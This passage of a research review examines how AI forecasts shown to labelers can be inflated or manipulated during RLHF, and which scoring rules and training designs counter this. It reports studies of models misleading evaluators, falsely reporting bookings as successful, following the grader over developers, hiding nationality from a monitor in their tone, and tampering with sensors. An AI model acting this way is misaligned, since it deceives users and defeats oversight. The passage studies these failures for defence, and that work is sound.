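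Training can inflate forecasts gradually. Suppose the policy happens to write plan B twice, once with a forecast of 0.6 and once with 0.95. A labeler with $w = 0.5$ estimates 0.65 for the first copy and 0.825 for the second, and so picks the second. The migration is the same in both, so this comparison can only train the reward model to give higher forecasts higher scores. Reinforcement learning then makes high forecasts more common.

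Labelers may eventually notice that the policy forecasts 0.95 for every plan. The weight they give its forecasts then falls toward 0 and they return to their first guesses, which also removes the benefit of forecasting. They would take longer to notice if the policy gave accurate forecasts for plans they can check and inflated ones for the rest.

### Routes from the policy to the forecast

A policy can influence forecasts without writing them. The table compares four routes of influence with the kind of decoupling in *RLHS*, where a world model predicts the outcome of a purchase from a prompt that omits the sales conversation.

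| Route | Example | Does RLHS-style decoupling block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes the forecast | It gives both plans 0.95 | Yes |
| The policy's text enters the forecaster's prompt | The plan calls its copying step "thoroughly tested", and the forecast rises | Only if the forecaster can do without the text |
| The policy and the forecaster share weights or a reward | Training for approval makes forecasts more optimistic in general | No |
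| The policy selects which true outcomes the labeler sees | It mentions the 0.9 chance of success and leaves out the eight hours offline | Only if someone else decides which outcomes to forecast |

A policy can come to use any of these routes without intending to. If labelers prefer outputs that happen to come with better-looking forecasts, training will make such outputs more common. But a policy that pursued approval as a goal could use a route at the first opportunity, without first being rewarded many times for doing so by accident.

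The least obvious problem arises when the assistant and the forecaster share weights. The decoupling argument for RLHS assumes that the world model stays fixed, but training that rewards an assistant's optimistic answers changes the weights that also produce its forecasts, so the forecasts may become more optimistic too. The experiment in which the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes doesn't test this, because the researchers collected their preference pairs before training and never needed forecasts from the trained assistant. Sharing a reward is riskier still. If the developer rewards the forecaster whenever labelers approve, optimistic forecasts get more reward even when the two models have separate weights.

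A policy can mislead a labeler with forecasts that are all correct by choosing which ones to show. The assistant in RLHS that concealed a cheaper dishwasher benefited from this kind of omission, because the customer's hindsight covered only the dishwasher they had bought.

### Approval that rose without correctness

No study discussed here tested whether training teaches a policy to inflate displayed forecasts. The closest findings are about policies that learned to win approval through other claims and evidence.

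In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate answers that small language models gave before and after ordinary RLHF. In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run tests.

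The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences recorded by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

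| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

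After RLHF, the outputs were harder to judge. The question-answering models made up more convincing statistics, quoted passages selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Incorrect programs became more complicated, which led evaluators to rely on tests, and the programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. The evaluators had not become lazier. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs than before (558 seconds, up from 540).

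Those tests resemble a forecast that reports only some of the true outcomes. Each test correctly showed what the program would do with one input, but none covered the inputs on which it failed. The policy hadn't seen the evaluators' tests during training, so it had learned to satisfy the kind of test that people tend to write. A policy could likewise learn which dangers labelers usually look for in a forecast and produce plans that fail in other ways.

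Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward is the likely cause. The study's main limits are that evaluators had little time and the models were small and much weaker than current ones. More time would help evaluators, but a more capable policy could produce errors that are harder to find.

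### False reports of success

The policies in Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, learned to misreport outcomes directly. The researchers trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a booking, and the tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told users the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

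In another setting, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it in the short term and gave better ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which corresponds to the selection route in the table.

The policy could also limit this behavior to the users it worked on. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful habits, the trained assistant encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid labeler who will judge it, so it has less chance to adapt to individuals. But it can distinguish between kinds of plans, and it could learn to inflate forecasts only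 for those that labelers find hard to check.

The study also bears on whether intent is necessary. When the researchers gave the therapy assistant a hidden scratchpad, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely expressed openly harmful motives. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this result can't rule out intent. But a developer who searches the reasoning for a plan to deceive could find a sincere-looking explanation instead.

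All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behavior. The results show what a policy can learn from such feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it.

### Following whatever the grader rewards

A policy that has learned only that high forecasts earn approval will inflate them in situations like those it trained on. If it has instead learned to do whatever its grader rewards, it could start inflating forecasts as soon as they affect its grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this more general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

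They used checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of thousands of fabricated memos, articles and papers. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. A model that follows its developers should be more honest after the first set, and one that follows its grader should be more honest after the second.

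Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, though using it was the way to finish their task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards task completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew on average relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, although the trend was weak or uncertain in some evaluations.

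The documents may have affected more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. Still, the late checkpoint's honesty clearly depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

A similar experiment could test displayed forecasts. A developer would train one copy of a policy on documents describing labelers who rely heavily on forecasts, and another copy on documents describing labelers who ignore them. If the first copy then gave higher forecasts for the same plans, the developer would know that the policy adjusts its forecasts to win approval. Training on documents is useful here because a capable model may recognize a direct question as a test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that read about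 a grader's preference in the prompt, treated it as a trap, and did the opposite.

### When an accurate forecast hides the outcome

In the cases so far, the labeler went wrong because a forecast was false or incomplete. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which the forecast is accurate. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted video, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

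Many possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor would correctly forecast a video in which the diamond looks safe, and people would approve the actions.

The same problem can arise in the migration example. Suppose the forecaster predicts what the company's monitoring page will show the next morning, and a plan includes a command that keeps the page from listing any table that fails to copy. A forecast of 0.95 that the page will show a complete migration could be perfectly calibrated even if customer records are missing. Decoupling can't help, because the policy has changed the measured result and the forecaster correctly predicts that result.

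More measurements would catch this particular plan. The forecaster could, for example, also predict whether the old and new databases contain the same number of records. Christiano and colleagues think such checks are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once. They would prefer to ask the predictor what is going on, since it must in some sense represent the tampering in order to predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it.

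Their first proposal is to add a "reporter" to the predictor, a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on easy cases in which they know the answer. But two different reporters would pass this training: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true, and a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ exactly when the video misleads people.

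Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. Suppose labelers answer 1,000 questions about past migrations and get 30 wrong because the monitoring page misled them. A reporter that answers truthfully matches 970 of their answers, while one that simulates the labelers matches all 1,000, so training would favor the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally for its goal under every change in its environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator, and feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee the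 honest one.

The second theorem shows that a risk exists but doesn't estimate its size. Real training may favor one kind of reporter, for instance because it is simpler to learn. The proof also covers only methods that treat all robustly capable agents alike, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal computations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one such research direction, which aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

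Developers who display forecasts should choose the predicted event carefully. It is better to predict whether the new database will contain every record than whether the monitoring page will report success, provided that the people who train the forecaster check the records themselves.

### Freezing the forecaster and removing persuasive text

The simplest protection is a separate forecaster that the developer freezes before training starts, so that training for approval can't change it. But the policy can still exploit the forecaster's fixed errors, and if the forecaster reads the policy's text, that text can carry hidden signals.

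Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, found an example with loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality. A decision then had to rely on the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality determined the correct answer, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model reported a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income.

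The researchers then used a frozen model as the decision maker and rewarded each summary according to the decision the model made after reading it. The policy again learned to encode nationality in the tone, and the model's decisions changed accordingly. Although the frozen model could not adapt to the policy, the policy could still learn how to influence it.

Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback and name RLHS as an example of that approach. The comparison is only partly fair, because the world model in RLHS, unlike the frozen model, doesn't read the policy's text. But the simulated customer does read it, so hidden signals could still affect what the customer buys. The criticism applies fully to migration plans, because the forecaster has to read the plan.

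Reducing the plan to a list of commands would help, but the loan monitor's failure suggests that deleting obviously persuasive phrases isn't enough. Williams and colleagues found something similar when they used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

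Converting the plan to a fixed format leaves less room for tone, but it also discards information the forecaster should have, such as the policy's discovery that one of the old servers has a failing disk. The policy could submit factual claims separately, and software or a person could verify them before they reach the forecaster. This protects against false claims, but the policy could still submit only the true claims that favor its plan. To prevent this, the developer has to decide in advance which outcomes every forecast must cover, such as the chance of success, the hours offline and the chance of lost data.

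### Checking forecasts against real outcomes

Audits can expose inflated forecasts, however the inflation arose, as long as they measure the right outcome. Even a small audit can detect widespread inflation. Suppose the developer runs ten plans on a test copy of the database, all with forecasts of 0.95, and investigates if seven or fewer succeed. If the forecasts are accurate, this triggers an investigation only about 1% of the time. If each plan's real chance of success is 0.6, it does so about 83% of the time.

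Selective inflation is much harder to find. If only 2% of the plans with a forecast of 0.95 really have a 0.6 chance, the average success rate drops from 95% to 94.3%. An audit of 100 random plans would miss all the inflated ones about 13% of the time, and it would usually find at most about one extra failure, which looks like bad luck. The developer should also audit by type of plan, checking more often where labelers rely most on the forecast. If all the inflated forecasts concern copying between distant data centers, ten audits of that type have the same 83% chance of revealing them.

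The safest audits use a measurement that the plan can't affect, such as comparing the two databases on a separate machine. If an audit relied on the monitoring page from the earlier example, the plan that hides missing tables would pass.

Developers may be tempted to reward the policy based on audit results, since they want real success. This would remove much of the benefit of inflating forecasts, but it would also reward any plan that makes the audit look good.

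### Rewarding foresight without rewarding later results

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to remove the incentive for an early action that makes a later evaluation easier to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the current situation, $a_i$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer beforehand.

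Suppose a migration agent measures connection speeds before writing a plan, and the forecaster reads the measurements. An agent that measures only on quiet nights will get a more favorable forecast. The overseer prefers measurements from a mix of nights, so measuring only on quiet nights lowers the approval for that step by 0.05, but the better forecast raises the later plan's approval by 0.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts both effects, a net gain of 0.15, and reinforces the biased measurement. MONA counts only the loss of 0.05 for that step, so it discourages the biased measurement even if nobody has worked out how it would affect the forecast.

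The researchers tested a similar situation in programming. A model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA version received the same step-by-step feedback and had a lower measured reward, but it wrote better code.

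MONA addresses manipulation that a policy prepares over several steps, so it does not stop the policy from inflating a forecast in the same step that the labeler judges. The paper concludes that the policy still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for instance by making a rater expect good results. In the migration example, writing 0.95 next to both plans is a single step, so MONA would reinforce it just as ordinary training does. RLHS addresses this kind of single-step deception. Farquhar and colleagues argue that future systems with superhuman abilities would be safer with foresight feedback plus other protections against single-step deception. Those other protections would have to be substantial, since foresight feedback alone made most customers worse off in the RLHS shop.

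A displayed forecast also affects how much protection MONA offers. The paper ranks ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be. Delegating this prediction to a more capable predictor, as labelers do when they rely on a forecast, is less safe. Using simulated outcomes is less safe still, and using real outcomes brings back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper illustrates the risk of delegation with a prediction market on the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the method was illegitimate, so the overseer would approve of something they didn't understand.

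MONA also lowers performance, because the policy can't learn good strategies if the overseer doesn't see their value. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. The evidence for its benefits comes from two tasks with two steps each and a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the grid-world result and began testing approval from a learned model. It repeats the original paper's warning that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes.

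That warning is a problem for any forecaster that learns from audits. If the audits use the monitoring page, the forecaster learns that plans which hide missing tables "succeed", and it then shows labelers high forecasts for those plans. The policy gets approval for hiding missing tables, although nobody rewarded it directly for the result. A developer who wants both accurate forecasts and MONA's protection could train the forecaster on migrations that people planned and checked themselves, and use audits of the policy's plans to decide when to stop trusting the forecaster.

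## Rewarding a forecaster for honest predictions about each option

If a forecaster is never trained on labelers' approval, the natural alternative is to reward it for accuracy. This works well as long as forecasts don't influence what people do. But when people use the forecasts to choose between two plans, the forecaster can sometimes get a higher reward by making a false prediction about the plan they reject.

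### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score can serve as a payment once it has a minus sign, so that higher is better. A forecast of $f$ then earns $-(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0). If the true chance is $p$, the expected payment is

$$-p(1-f)^2-(1-p)f^2 = -(f-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The forecast appears only in the first term, which is highest when $f=p$. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Plan B in the migration example has a 0.6 chance of success, so an honest forecast scores −0.24 on average, while an inflated forecast of 0.95 scores about −0.36.

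The second term, $-p(1-p)$, depends only on how predictable the event is. A perfect forecaster averages −0.25 on events with a 50% chance and −0.09 on events with a 90% chance. Other strictly proper rules also give higher expected scores on some questions than on others. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is a straight line as $p$ varies, and an honest forecaster's expected score at each $p$ is the highest value on any of these lines. Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that the upper edge of a set of straight lines must be convex. Under a strictly proper rule this edge is curved, so an honest forecaster's expected score can't be the same for every $p$. This does no harm if the forecaster can't influence which questions it gets.

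### The forecast that nobody checks

A forecaster can influence which option somebody takes when the choice depends on its forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. In it, the first option has a 0.5 chance of success and the second has 0.25. The decision maker takes the option with the higher forecast, sees how it turns out, and pays the forecaster the Brier score for that option.

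| Forecast for the first option | Forecast for the second | Option taken | Expected payment | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | First | −0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Second | −0.19 | 25% |

Understating the first option's chance of success raises the forecaster's payment and halves the decision maker's chance of success. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false forecast, because nobody tries the first option. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) works through the example with the log score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. An honest forecast then earns about −0.69 and the false one about −0.56.

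The forecast for the chosen plan is correct in both rows. The forecaster would therefore look perfectly calibrated in an audit of only the plans labelers chose, even if its false forecasts about the rejected plans had led them to the worse plan every time.

This incentive exists only for some pairs of options. If the better option has chance $p$ of success and the worse one $q$, the forecaster gains from misreporting when $p(1-p) > q(1-q)$, that is, when $p+q<1$. The migration plans, at 0.9 and 0.6, don't create this incentive because the better plan's outcome is also easier to predict. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where even the best plan usually fails and the forecaster can confidently predict that a hopeless plan will fail.

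That condition assumes the decision maker follows the forecasts. If a labeler gives them little weight, the forecaster has a different incentive to misreport. For example, the labeler whose first guesses were 0.6 for plan A and 0.7 for plan B might give the forecasts a weight of 0.2. Honest forecasts then produce estimates of 0.66 and 0.68, so the labeler picks B. If the developer runs the chosen plan, the forecaster earns −0.24 on average. Understating B's chance as 0.4 lowers the labeler's estimate for B to 0.64, which switches the choice to A and raises the average payment to −0.09. Here the false forecast happens to lead to the better plan, but the labeler cannot tell this case from the harmful one.

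Boeken and colleagues also prove that, if the decision maker may respond to forecasts in any way, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee accurate forecasts even for the option taken. A decision maker might, for example, take the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are accurate or nearly so. The forecaster would then score better by giving forecasts wrong enough to make the decision maker choose the more predictable option.

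### Choosing at random

The first repair gives every option some chance of a test. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2011, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, set out the calculation. The decision maker takes option $j$ with probability $\phi_j$ and divides the usual payment $s_j$ by that probability. An option with a 1% chance therefore carries a weight of 100. The expected payment is

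$$\sum_j \phi_j \cdot \frac{1}{\phi_j}\,\mathbb{E}[s_j] = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[s_j].$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected total is the same as if the decision maker tried every option. In the example, honest predictions score about $-0.25-0.19=-0.44$, while understating the first option as 0.2 scores about $-0.34-0.19=-0.53$. These expected totals stay the same even if the decision maker takes the apparently better option 99% of the time.

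The decision maker must know the probabilities exactly and be willing to take every option, however bad. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when an option is bad enough, and points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Small probabilities also make the rewards erratic. If the second option has a 1% chance of being tested and succeeds after an honest forecast of 0.25, the forecaster loses about 56 points. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses simulations to study agents that each hold part of the relevant information and learn from rewards of this general kind.

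### Paying for good decisions

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a rule in 2020 that needs no randomness. It pays the forecaster whatever the decision maker gains:

$$S = U(a_F, y),$$

where $a_F$ is the option that looks best according to the forecasts, $y$ is the outcome and $U$ is its value to the decision maker. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, honest forecasts earn 0.5 on average in the Othman–Sandholm example, and steering the decision maker to the second option earns 0.25.

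The drawback is that forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 earn just as much as the honest 0.5 and 0.25, because they lead to the same choice. The decision maker gets a good recommendation with unreliable numbers attached. Boeken and colleagues correct this for the option taken by adding a small payment for accuracy:

$$S = U(a_F,y) + \Delta \cdot S'(f_{a_F},y).$$

Here $S'$ is a strictly proper score for that option's forecast. $U$ and $S'$ both run from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ must be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two options. In the example the gap is 0.25, so $\Delta = 0.2$ is small enough. With $S' = 1-(f-y)^2$, an honest forecaster receives a reward of 0.65. The reward falls to about 0.62 if the forecaster inflates the first forecast to 0.9, and to about 0.41 if it steers to the second option.

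This works only if the decision maker knows a minimum gap in advance. If two plans might differ in value by only 0.01, accuracy must count for less than a hundredth as much as the decision. The rule also lets the forecaster misreport the rejected option as long as the choice stays the same. For example, it could forecast 0.45 instead of 0.25 for the second option without any loss. That matters to a labeler who wants to know how much safety plan A adds in return for its eight hours offline.

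The larger obstacle is that the method needs $U$, and developers collect labels largely because they can't write down a formula for what people want. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's values or their ability to report those values honestly.

### Paying only for the error

Another approach removes the part of the score that made predictable options attractive. If the forecaster received $-(f-p)^2$, without the term $-p(1-p)$, an honest forecast would earn zero whichever option somebody took, and steering would gain nothing. Nobody knows $p$, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this squared error, which they call a divergence, from repeated outcomes. If somebody tries an option $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of the attempts succeed, the estimate is

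$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

If the forecast is 0.6 and eight of ten attempts succeed, the estimated squared error is $0.04 - 0.16/9$, or about 0.022. Single estimates are noisy and can be negative, but they are right on average, which is all the incentive requires.

The method needs at least two outcomes, under the same forecasts, for each option it scores. For a migration plan, the developer could get these outcomes by running the plan repeatedly on a test copy. An option that nobody tries still gets no score, so the forecaster has no incentive either to misreport its consequences or to predict them accurately.

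### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to score forecasters against each other. Each of $n$ forecasters predicts the result of every option, and forecaster $i$ receives

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is its ordinary score for the option taken. The payments add up to zero. A more predictable option raises everybody's ordinary score, so the advantage cancels.

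Suppose two forecasters face the Othman–Sandholm example, and the decision maker takes the option with the highest forecast from either one. If both understate the first option as 0.2, the decision maker takes the second and both earn zero. Either forecaster can gain by honestly reporting 0.5 for the first option, because the decision maker then takes it and the honest forecaster earns an average of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ at the other's expense. So forecasters that each maximize their own payment won't both keep understating the first option.

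Hudson's main theorem generalizes this reasoning. If at least two forecasters know the true probabilities and the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each option, then in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses the best option and every forecaster reports that option's chances honestly. An equilibrium is a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson also proves that any rule achieving this without favoring particular outcomes, options or forecasters must be zero-sum. The zero-sum rule doesn't require $U$, which makes it much more suitable for labeling than rewarding good decisions.

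Forecasts for rejected options may still be somewhat wrong, but very large errors won't last, because a rival could persuade the decision maker to take the misjudged option and gain from the other forecaster's mistake. To get strictly honest forecasts for more options, the decision maker can choose at random among the acceptable ones. Unlike the 2011 method, this never requires taking a catastrophic option.

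Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favored actions with higher predicted value. Training deliberately accounted for how each forecast would change the decision.

Without competition, the forecaster became the most accurate on the actions taken, because it steered the decision maker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition between two differing forecasts from one model also removed steering that the model had already learned, faster than ending the reward for steering did. Hudson suggests that this version led to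 a wider range of actions during training.

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and real forecasters won't. In the experiment, competition still worked when the two forecasts differed, but both forecasts came from the same model. Two copies of a model may also make the same mistake, and their scores won't reveal it because neither copy loses to the other.

### A forecaster with a stake in the choice

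The forecasters discussed so far have had no stake in the decision apart from their payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who do have a stake. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall instead if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

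A policy that writes forecasts for its own plans is in a similar position, because it gains when the labeler approves. Suppose a plan has a 0.6 chance of success, the labeler approves any plan with a forecast of at least 0.7, and the developer observes the outcome either way. Reporting 0.7 lowers the expected Brier reward by only $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the policy gains by exaggerating if approval is worth more than that. Multiplying the Brier reward by 100 would deter this exaggeration if approval is worth less than 1, but the policy could still report 0.7 for a plan with a true chance of 0.69 and lose only 0.01.

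Boutilier's remedy is a compensation payment that cancels the expert's stake:

$$\text{net score} = \text{compensation} + \text{the expert's own benefit from the decision}.$$

The decision maker chooses the compensation so that the net score is proper. If the forecaster receives a \$100 kickback whenever the mayor rents the hall, the mayor could pay \$100 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, plus an ordinary payment for accuracy. This requires knowing the size of the stake. A decision maker who knows it only roughly can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecasts will stray from the forecaster's beliefs. These limits are tighter if the payment is especially sensitive to errors near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

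Developers know the explicit reward they give a policy for approval, but if they gave the same reward for rejected plans, approval would no longer teach the policy to write better ones. They could instead use approval to train the text of the plan and accuracy to train the text of the forecast, but this would help only partly because both rewards would change the same weights. A separate forecaster avoids the conflict between the two rewards more reliably.

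### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Forecasting heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road, and forecasting a wave of infections can lead to measures that prevent it. Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose engineers rehearse a migration only if its forecast chance of success is below 0.85. The actual chance is 0.9 with a rehearsal and 0.75 without one. Any forecast below 0.85 is then too low, and any other forecast is too high.

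Conditioning on the action solves this. The pair of forecasts "0.9 with a rehearsal, 0.75 without" stays correct whatever the engineers do after reading it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can influence which, a conditional forecast is sure to have a correct answer only if it can't affect the outcome except through the action. A forecast conditional on "plan A" fails this test if the engineers also decide whether to rehearse after reading it. Similarly, Hudson points out that a forecast conditional on the choice of restaurant, but not the meal, could still influence what the diner orders.

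An advantage of showing forecasts only to labelers is that the people who carry out the plan can't react to them. This advantage disappears if the finished product shows users the same forecasts.

Conditioning makes a correct answer possible, but the forecaster may still misreport it. The Othman–Sandholm forecaster makes conditional forecasts, yet it has an incentive to misreport because it can influence which condition holds.

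### A predictor without a stake in its effects

A forecaster has this incentive only if its training rewards it for the effects of its forecasts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing such rewards. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The proposal comes from LawZero, an organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

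The predictor would learn from a fixed set of data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from its starting assumptions and that data. Developers must not reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happens after they deploy it. They may add those outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary facts for the predictor to explain.

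The rule also applies to choosing between finished versions of a forecaster. Suppose a developer tests two versions in the Othman–Sandholm example and keeps the one that scores better on the options people took. The honest version scores −0.25 on average and the steering version −0.19, so the developer keeps the steering version, even though neither was trained to steer. Comparing the versions on a fixed set of past cases avoids this.

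The training data also distinguishes facts from claims. If a migration plan calls its copying step "thoroughly tested", the data records that the plan's author made this claim. The predictor assigns a separate probability to whether the step was in fact thoroughly tested. If the predictor learns this distinction, it addresses one way a policy can influence a forecaster. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting ordinary text into such records must achieve but don't supply a finished method.

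A separate safeguard would withhold any prediction whose release appears to raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite this safeguard:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can compute either quantity in practice. The proof is short if we assume $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, so the case for safety depends on both quantities being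 small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards that coordination.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on a single wrong forecast shown beside a migration plan. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by limited data or computing power, and it assumes that nobody has chosen the data to produce harmful predictions. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a predictor might contain knowledge it can't express in words, so their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

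Their formal definition of disinterest also leaves a gap. It requires a predictor to treat futures alike if they are equivalent under its starting assumptions. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random and the predictions influence its direction. The definition rules out a predictor that always steers the number toward +5, since −5 is its mirror image, but allows one that always steers it toward 0.

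*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system in an earlier version of the proposal would develop the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the training method would fall short in both theory and practice. The 2026 paper responds to the first objection in more detail for the predictor itself, but its guarantees don't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. The practical objection will remain open until somebody trains such a system at scale. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Bengio, training one from scratch would be expensive, and LawZero has raised about \$35 million.

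### From decisions to labels

Hudson considers a case close to RLHF. A policy generates several actions, the developer can carry out only one, and a reward model has to judge the rest by their predicted outcomes. If the forecaster favored predictable options, training would teach the policy to generate predictable actions instead of good ones. The reward model also needs accurate forecasts for the actions the developer doesn't carry out, but most of the repairs don't guarantee them.

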